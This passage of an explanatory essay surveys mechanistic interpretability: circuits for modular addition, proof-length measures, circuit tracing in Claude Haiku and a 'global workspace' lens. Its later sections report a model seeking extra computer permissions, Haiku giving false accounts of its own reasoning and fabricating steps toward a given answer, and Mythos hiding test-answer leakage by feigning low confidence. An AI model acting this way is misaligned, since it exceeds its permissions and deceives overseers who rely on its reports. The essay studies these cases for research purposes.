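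cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

The case of p = 5 and k = 1 is small enough to do by hand. Each step around the circle is then 72°. For a = 3 and b = 4, the angles are 216° and 288°, which add up to 504°, or one full turn and 144°. That is the position of 2, the remainder when 7 is divided by 5. The scores are:

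| Possible answer c | a + b − c | Angle after removing full turns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 144° | −0.809 |
| 1 | 6 | 72° | 0.309 |
| 2 | 5 | 0° | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 288° | 0.309 |
| 4 | 3 | 216° | −0.809 |

The network has no angles to add, only their cosines and sines, so it uses a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

In the example this is (−0.809 × 0.309) − (−0.588 × −0.951), or −0.809, which is the cosine of 144°. A similar rule gives the sine.

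With p = 113, a single frequency barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. For k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. The network therefore adds the scores for five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer gets 5 and the answer that is off by 8 gets only about 1.4, because two of the other frequencies give it negative scores.

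Nanda and colleagues supported this account with several kinds of evidence. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies are significant in the network's representation of its inputs, and later parts of the network use five of those six. The network has 512 neurons, units that each combine many inputs into one number. For 433 of them, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency closely fits that number. The five cosine terms account for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

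The network's error rose significantly when the researchers removed any of the five frequencies from its scores, and fell by 70% when they removed everything else. The better evidence that their account describes this network is that they read the five frequencies off its own parameters and that it does badly without them. The improvement alone wouldn't show this, since replacing the network with a calculator would also reduce the error. From the account, one can work out why the network gives an answer and what changing a part would do, so the account is an explanatory theory, at least to a good approximation.

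They then used it to explain grokking. Throughout training, they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. In the first 1,400 passes through the examples, the network memorised them. Between then and pass 9,400, the circle method gradually took shape, although the network's answers to new pairs were still poor. Those answers improved suddenly during the next few thousand passes, as the memorised ones faded. The likely cause is weight decay, a part of the training code that keeps pushing parameters towards zero, because the circle method works with smaller parameters than memorising does. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks did not grok.

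So researchers needed a theory of the mechanism to explain what the training had done, although Lillicrap and Kording had recommended starting with the training. Even with this theory, Nanda and colleagues could not predict *when* the sudden improvement would come.

Lillicrap and Kording could reply that adding on a circle is more like noughts and crosses than like recognising balloons, and that they expected people to be good at modelling simple domains. The researchers also already knew trigonometry, which helped them see what a row of waves might be for, just as knowing about adders would have helped with the chip. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) says that exact analysis is harder for other kinds of modular arithmetic, because not all of them have a known formula to look for.

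### The Clock and the Pizza

Later the same year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks, with p = 59, could add in another way. They called this method the Pizza, and gave the name Clock to the one Nanda and colleagues had described.

Both methods place the numbers on a circle. The Clock adds their angles by multiplying cosines and sines. The Pizza takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers. The midpoint's direction from the center is halfway between their angles, or exactly opposite, and doubling it gives the sum of the angles in either case. For 3 and 4 in the example, halfway between 216° and 288° is 252°, and twice that is 504°, the same total as before. A network can use the Pizza method without multiplying its inputs together.

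But if the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the centre and has no direction. On an ordinary clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, though the sums differ. The Pizza's scores are therefore the Clock's scores multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, which shrinks as the numbers approach opposite sides. For three pairs whose remainder is 2 when p = 5 and k = 1, the correct answer gets:

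| Pair | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.809 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.309 |

Networks of both types reached perfect accuracy, so nobody could have told them apart by their answers, but their scores differed. In a standard transformer, a mechanism called attention uses the inputs to determine how much weight each of them gets. Zhong and colleagues fixed these weights in one network and then reduced that network to a single circle. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. The network was right only 33% of the time with one circle but 91% of the time with three, so its circles compensate for one another's errors.

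Networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock fairly sharply as Zhong and colleagues gave attention a larger role. However, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers passed a strict test for having circles at all. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left these for later study.

More recently, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both methods carry out one more general algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets people find a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 (7 × 13) leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. A prime such as 113 doesn't split into factors like this, but a network can do something similar.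 For each frequency, its neurons respond to a group of possible answers that are close together on that circle, and the correct answer is the one that belongs to every group. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers.

McCracken and colleagues also hope to settle an earlier disagreement. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the idea of adding angles to other operations, such as rearranging a list. Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained in the same way to rearrange lists, and found a method based on groups of equivalent items instead. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that their looser notion of a group covers both cases, and leave this for others to test.

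On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are like two programs that carry out the same algorithm in different code. In Creel's terms, a researcher could have functional transparency without knowing which of the two a network uses. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, goes further and denies that the two designs produce distinct circuits at all. The researchers studied all the neurons for each circle together, across hundreds of circuits, and say that the representations have equivalent shapes.

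How much of this matters depends on the question. The general algorithm is enough to explain why a network gets its sums right. Predicting which sums will give the top answers nearly equal scores also requires knowing whether the scores depend on the distance between the numbers being added.

Other researchers have extended the results. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks, which take their inputs one at a time, also use only a few frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a single mathematical account of how two-layer networks add, why training from random numbers reliably leads to these frequencies, and why grokking happens when it does. This is probably the most complete theory anyone has of a trained network, though the network does only one kind of sum.

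### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Choosing between rival accounts would be easier if we could measure how much understanding each one provides. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) suggests measuring how much an account shortens a proof of the network's accuracy. The paper tests this idea on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers.

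If the input is four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million. Running the network on all of them would prove exactly how accurate it is, but like the exhaustive check of a multiplication program, this takes no understanding. Suppose a researcher believes that the network gives most weight to the largest number and then copies it to the output. In the simplest case, she could compare the weights for each pair of numbers and test the copying for each number separately. From these 4,160 checks, she could work out a minimum accuracy for all 16.8 million inputs.

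*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general procedure, in which a checking program takes the network's parameters and a proposed explanation and calculates a minimum accuracy that the network is certain to reach. Because the program uses the worst case for anything it hasn't checked, a bad explanation leads to a weak guarantee rather than a false one. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding leads to shorter proofs, and that explanations closer to what the network does give stronger guarantees.

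The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. If 100 parts of a network each depart from the explanation by 0.01, a proof has to allow for a total error of 1. If the errors are as likely to be positive as negative, they mostly cancel, and the total is usually closer to 0.1. A very good explanation can therefore still yield a poor guarantee. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might have to settle for estimates of what typically happens. Their networks had one attention-only layer, and the proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into them.

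Proof length is a better measure than whether a proof exists, because it distinguishes an exhaustive check from an argument that uses an idea. But a computer might find a short proof that is no easier to follow than a compressed table of square roots. A short proof shows that the network has a regularity someone could understand, but a person still has to work out what that regularity is.

### Several explanations for one network

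An explanation can also pass every test and still have rivals that pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are only true or false. The networks were so small that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. In all their experiments, more than one passed:

- Different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour.
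- One part could have several interpretations.
- Several algorithms could match the network's internal causes and effects.
- One algorithm could match different sets of internal values.

Two interpretations of an electronic component can fit every possible measurement of its voltages equally well. Suppose the component's output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. If high means true, the component computes "and", because its output is true only when both inputs are. If high means false, it computes "or", because its output is false only when both inputs are.

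For many purposes this does no harm, since both descriptions predict the same voltages and an engineer could repair the component with either. Other rival descriptions make different predictions. If two parts of a network can each do the whole job, removing one may change nothing, while removing both ruins the result. A researcher who removes only one will wrongly conclude that it was idle. Zhong and colleagues distinguished the Pizza from the Clock by looking at the scores as well as the answers. Méloux and colleagues mention a framework that requires an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria. But researchers have not agreed on a common framework, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* calls the field "pre-paradigmatic".

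The networks in the study were tiny, which may exaggerate the problem. A function of two true-or-false inputs has only four possible input combinations, so few cases could reveal a wrong explanation. A network that processes photographs has vastly more inputs on which to test an explanation, but it also has far more candidate explanations, too many to list.

The makers of an ordinary program can settle Moor's question of which theory its instructions express, and the designer of a chip can say which voltage means true. Nobody made such decisions for a trained network, so when two interpretations predict exactly the same results, researchers can only choose the one they find more useful.

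## How much of a large language model has been explained?

A large language model is a transformer, like the networks that add on a circle, but much larger. Companies train it to continue text of every kind, so one set of parameters handles grammar, geography, arithmetic and medicine. The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes each token through many layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called the token's activations. Researchers can read all these numbers, but the numbers aren't labelled with what they represent.

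### From neurons to features

Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a guide to this research, gives an example with three neurons. The first and second firing together might mean "cat", the first and third might mean "chair", and the second and third might mean "bread". A thousand neurons form almost half a million such pairs, which leaves room for many more concepts than neurons. But a researcher who watched only the first neuron would see it respond to both cats and chairs, and would find nothing in common between them to explain why.

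Researchers try to undo this mixing by training a second network to rewrite the activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each entry is a feature, a pattern of activity that stands for something, such as Texas or the word "rabbit". Researchers label a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active, so the label is a guess about what those texts share.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a method from a companion paper (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). They built a second network, with 30 million features, to stand in for the parts of Haiku that process each token separately. For one prompt at a time, they calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others, removed the weak connections,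 and manually grouped features with related meanings. The result is a diagram of a circuit, a set of connected features that together perform a step of computation.

Given a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku correctly answered Austin. In the diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. To test this on Haiku itself, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered Sacramento. The intermediate step is therefore real, but the diagram also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku seems to work out the answer and remember it at the same time.

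### How the model adds 36 and 59

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it computes the approximate size of the sum separately from its last digit. One group of features responds to adding a number near 36 to one near 60, and activates a feature for sums near 92. Another responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

The two groups can give the answer only together. Suppose the rough estimate places the sum between 88 and 97. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, and here it is 95. This account also implies how certain faults would change the answer. If the rough estimate were ten too low and the last digit were still right, Haiku should answer 85, not 94.

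The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no sum. One of these texts cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and Haiku had to predict the year. The journal began in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, or 1995 for volume 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. It would have been hard to guess that a model uses the same feature for sums and citations.

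When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described a different process, the textbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before, so Haiku had given a correct theory of addition but an incorrect theory of how it adds. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns one process for adding and another for explaining addition, which imitates the explanations in its training text.

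Researchers have found other methods in other language models. Nikankin and colleagues describe a "bag of heuristics", a set of small rules that each respond to a pattern in the numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a version of the Clock method that represents numbers along a helix. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since the models differ and a single model can use several methods at once.

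### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure depends on which prompts they chose and on what satisfied them, so it doesn't measure how much of Haiku they have explained. They add that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Some of the gaps have a known cause. The second network copies Haiku's attention, which moves information between tokens, but does not explain it. In a French prompt for the opposite of "small", an important connection between the features for "opposite" and "large" seems to run through attention, so the diagram leaves it out. Wherever the second network fails to match Haiku, the researchers also add correction terms that nobody can interpret.

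When researchers find nothing with this method, they often can't tell whether the method missed something. When asked for a rhyming couplet, the language model Haiku activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line. When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a line ending in "habit". Lindsey and colleagues found such planning in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned the rhyme, or the 30 million features they used may not have included one for the planned word.

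"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also reports that almost every prompt set off several mechanisms at once, and that only "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe Haiku faithfully. The published diagrams summarize graphs that are themselves summaries. The finding that Haiku works out the state before the capital is true of one prompt, but readers can't infer from it that Haiku would do the same for a less famous city.

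### A shared workspace

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a language model has a small set of representations that it can put into words and use for many different tasks, while most of its processing happens outside this set. They call the set a workspace, an idea borrowed from neuroscience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this division to the difference between planning where to shop, which people can describe, and adjusting their posture, which they usually don't notice.

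To find these representations, they measured how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would change the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. A table of such rates of change is called a Jacobian. They averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 prompts because a single prompt can be misleading. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a British text about the Napoleonic Wars, where the idea of an enemy makes the word "France" more likely, although it doesn't do so in general.

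With the averaged table J, they can turn the activations h at any layer into a score for every token:

scores = softmax(U · norm(J · h))

Here, norm rescales the numbers, U (the model's usual last step) gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities are the words that the activations generally make the model more likely to produce, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens.

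They applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the representation of "spider" for that of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

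The researchers also tested whether these representations matter more than others that carry the same information. They built a representation of each hidden step without using the lens, then split it into a part the lens could express and a remainder. The lens part usually contained only 10% to 15% of the variation, but exchanging it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for exchanging the remainder. When they also kept the remainder from influencing the lens part in later layers, that 28% fell to 6%.

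In another experiment, they gave Sonnet passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace:

| Task | Normal result | Result after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
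| Say whether the passage switches language, after researchers insert a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Sonnet could therefore write in Spanish and detect a foreign sentence without the workspace, but couldn't answer questions about the language without it. Removing the ten strongest workspace representations at each token also affected some tasks much more than others. The heaviest form of this removal reduced accuracy on questions with a hidden step almost to zero, but barely affected multiple-choice tests or judgements about whether a text was positive or negative.

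Anthropic also published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the workspace in the brain, call the finding a landmark but list several differences between language models and the brain. For example, language models largely lack the circulating, self-sustaining activity of the brain's workspace.

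Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and worked on the circle method for addition, repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another company. He was persuaded that models keep a working memory for intermediate results, but not of all the more detailed claims about it. He calls the lens an approximation that will miss some concepts and report others that aren't there, partly because many concepts don't correspond to a single token. On some of his Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the hidden step. This weakens the evidence from those prompts, because the representation of the hidden step might contain part of the answer.

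### Theories or catalogues?

An explanatory theory has to support conclusions about cases nobody has examined. The account of addition does this within a narrow range, covering thousands of sums and some citations. Most of Lindsey and colleagues' other findings are closer to separate descriptions of individual behaviours. Haiku resembles Weizenbaum's patchworks in that knowing how it completes one couplet doesn't help anyone explain how it suggests a question for a patient with high blood pressure.

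The workspace is a better candidate for a general theory because it concerns how a whole model is organised. But it covers only part of what the model does, and almost everything that lets Sonnet write fluent Spanish lies outside it. It typically holds about 25 active representations at a time and accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. That figure understates its importance, since small parts of a system can have large effects.

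Nanda distinguishes between finding a model's variables and finding the algorithms that compute them, and says the lens finds only variables. In the processor that Jonas and Kording studied, the equivalent would be finding the registers, which hold the numbers the chip is working on, and learning to read and change them. That would be progress, and more than the methods borrowed from neuroscience achieved, but the researcher still wouldn't know how the chip adds.

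It is also hard to tell in advance which tasks the workspace theory applies to. Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks a model can still do without the workspace "automatic", and accept that people wouldn't always guess which tasks these are. They suggest that an automatic task could be defined as one that doesn't need the workspace. But then it would be true by definition that automatic tasks don't need it, and researchers would have to test each new task to find out whether it was automatic.

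The theory led to one unexpected prediction. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, training it to *say* something in one situation should change how it behaves in another. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the new representations from the workspace. Nanda thinks other theories could have suggested the same training, so he doesn't count the result as much evidence for this one.

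### The argument against a compact theory

Some researchers think the search for a theory of a whole language model is hopeless. Their argument extends Lillicrap and Kording's point about balloons. They argue that people can use a theory only if it is much shorter than what it explains, and that no short theory could cover the vast number of unrelated regularities a large model stores.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a version of this argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose parameters fill terabytes, to a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, a billion times shorter. If someone could, they say, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian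 in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

The step from a short explanation to a smaller model is correct for the network that adds on a circle, because one line of ordinary code can do the same job. Parts of a language model may also be larger than they need to be. But Hinton's remark is convincing for the parts that deal with pedestrians or balloons, since people searched for simple rules for decades and didn't find them.

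Researchers do not yet know how unrelated the stored regularities are. Haiku uses many of the same features for English, French and Chinese, and Lindsey and colleagues found more of this sharing in Haiku than in a smaller model. If the trend continues, some facts that look separate in a small model may have a common explanation in a larger one. But sharing has limits, because nobody can deduce that Austin is the capital of Texas from the fact that Sacramento is the capital of California.

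One reply, drawn from biology, accepts that such facts exist. The human genome has about three billion letters, which nobody could deduce from a short theory. But biologists have a short table that shows which amino acid each group of three letters stands for, and a general account of how cells copy genes and use them to build proteins. This theory explains how to read the genome, however long it is. Lindsey and colleagues hope for something similar for language models. They compare training to evolution, which follows simple principles but produces intricate mechanisms, and they point out that biologists described many organisms before finding the right concepts to explain them.

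Physicists have another way of dealing with enormous detail, which is to leave most of it out. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but anyone can predict that heating it in a sealed bottle from 300 to 330 kelvin will raise the pressure by 10%. This works because the differences between individual molecules average out. Language models also have regularities of this kind. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that, given enough data and training, a model's average prediction error is proportional to

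N^(−0.076),

where N is roughly the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters therefore reduces the error by about 5%. Researchers can use this to plan a model before they build it, but the formula says nothing about whether the model will be able to add. And while nobody cares where one molecule goes, people may care a great deal about one answer.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that a compressed explanation loses the rare cases for which no simple rule works, and that these are often the dangerous ones. That is a good objection to a list of tendencies, but researchers can also use a theory of why something works to find where it stops working, as happened with Minsky's square-root program. To do this for a language model, they would need a comparable theory of the part that fails.

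The argument therefore rules out a short theory from which someone could deduce every output of a language model, but not a short theory of how the model stores and combines what it has learned, accompanied by a long catalogue of what that is. Whether people could use the catalogue depends on how far they can understand one entry without the others, which is again Simon's question about near-decomposability. The evidence from Haiku is mixed. The features for the last digit of a sum work fairly independently of those for its size, but several mechanisms contribute to almost every answer. Cherniak expected a program for a whole mind to be more tangled than Haiku appears to be.

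### What the research is for

Hendrycks and Hiscott draw a practical conclusion from their argument, which is that researchers should spend less on looking for mechanisms. They say that more than a decade of work has produced almost no returns, and list methods that disappointed:

- Saliency maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of a network's layers with random values.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning, but responded to quite different sentences in another set of texts.
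- A team at DeepMind spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The group of neurons it identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
- Features from sparse autoencoders, an earlier version of the second network that Lindsey and colleagues used, were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

The list is a fair warning against believing early results, but it leaves out Lindsey and colleagues' study, which had appeared seven weeks earlier. The list also doesn't show that mechanisms are impossible to find, since somebody could have written a similar one about genetics in 1930, before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

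Their alternative is to study patterns of activity across many neurons, such as one that distinguishes honest from dishonest answers, and to strengthen or weaken these patterns without tracing how the model computes them. They think this would be enough to make models safer. Anthropic's experience with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that it can go wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers noticed that features for security risks were active when Mythos tried to gain extra permissions on a computer. When they suppressed these features, the model became *more* aggressive. The researchers had found the right features but misjudged their role, since the model had apparently been using them to recognise and avoid risky actions.

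Google DeepMind has moved part of the way towards Hendrycks and Hiscott's position. In March 2025, its researchers announced that they would give less priority to sparse autoencoders, and its interpretability team has since turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole models, and judges methods by whether they help with a practical problem. In line with this approach, Nanda expects the Jacobian lens to be moderately useful for examining DeepMind's Gemini models, mainly by suggesting hypotheses that people can then test in other ways. He wouldn't be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation, but says the same is true of basically every existing technique.

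Others defend the original aim. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that he was optimistic about achieving an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. That may be true of the network for modular addition, but nobody has shown it for a whole language model. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, want the field to examine its assumptions about what counts as an explanation.

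Lindsey and colleagues give a more practical defence. Once researchers suspect a particular mechanism, they can often test for it with simple tools, but somebody has to think of it first, and few people would have thought to look for addition in a citation. When their method works, a trained researcher can often spot the main steps for a prompt within ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two. They don't claim that it can establish that a model is safe. They say that finding nothing wrong would be only weak evidence of safety, because there is a significant chance that the method missed the problem.

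The two sides want different kinds of knowledge. A company that has to decide next week whether to release a model needs a reliable way to detect problems, but doesn't necessarily need to know why that method works. Predicting how the model will behave in a situation nobody has tested requires a theory, because a prediction made without one would be right only by luck.

### Taking the model's word for it

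Haiku's story about carrying the 1 shows that people can't rely on a model to explain why it gave an answer. In another case, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that was too hard for it, along with a target answer. Haiku worked backwards from the target and made up an intermediate result that would lead there, although what it wrote looked like an ordinary calculation. Dehaene and Naccache mention well-documented cases in which humans also invent explanations for their own behaviour.

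A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model uses it to reach the answer. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, removing workspace representations harmed Sonnet's performance on mathematical problems much less when Sonnet could write out the steps, probably because it could read intermediate results from its own text instead of keeping them in its activations. Such written steps are part of the mechanism that produces the answer, not an explanation written afterwards.

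Future models may not reason in a form people can follow. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. Even readable reasoning explains only the steps the model writes down. If a model writes "36 + 59 = 95" in the middle of a longer calculation, the reader can see the sum but not how the model computed it.

### Theories that only an AI system holds

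Researchers have also begun to train AI systems to explain other AI systems. Astral Codex Ten describes interpreters that receive a model's activations and report in plain English what the model is working on. In one test, the model Mythos accidentally found the answers to the questions it was supposed to solve. According to the interpreter, Mythos had decided to give the correct answer with low confidence because high confidence would look suspicious, and its answer did express low confidence.

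An interpreter may contain a lot of information about the model it reads without being able to convey it to people. It is itself a trained network, so using it gives people a second network they don't understand. It also tends to guess when it lacks information, and it may miss kinds of misbehaviour that didn't occur in its training.

Researchers can check an interpreter by training another network to reconstruct the original activations from the interpreter's text. If the reconstruction is accurate, the text must contain most of the information. But the two networks could develop their own conventions, in which a phrase carries a meaning that no human reader would notice. Researchers can also test a specific claim directly. If the interpreter's text describes Texas as an intermediate step toward the answer "Austin", they can replace the model's representation of Texas with one of California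 and see whether the answer changes. They can do this even if they would never have found the intermediate step themselves.

Suppose a future interpreter passes every such test and can predict what any change to a model will do. Whether people then understand the model depends on what the interpreter can teach them. If it discovers a principle like the circle method and explains it, people who follow the explanation have the theory too, even though they didn't discover it.

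If all the interpreter can do is make correct predictions, people are no better off than the owner of the table of square roots, no matter how good their reasons are for relying on them.

In the intermediate case, people can understand any single answer from the interpreter but not all the information it holds. They are like a team whose members each know one part of a program, as long as they can judge the answers and combine them. Suppose a doctor asks why a network classified a mole as cancerous. If the interpreter lists three features of the mole and explains how they combine, she can compare this with what she knows about melanomas. If the accurate answer is a list of ten thousand small influences, she could test any one of them and still be unable to say why together they produced that classification.
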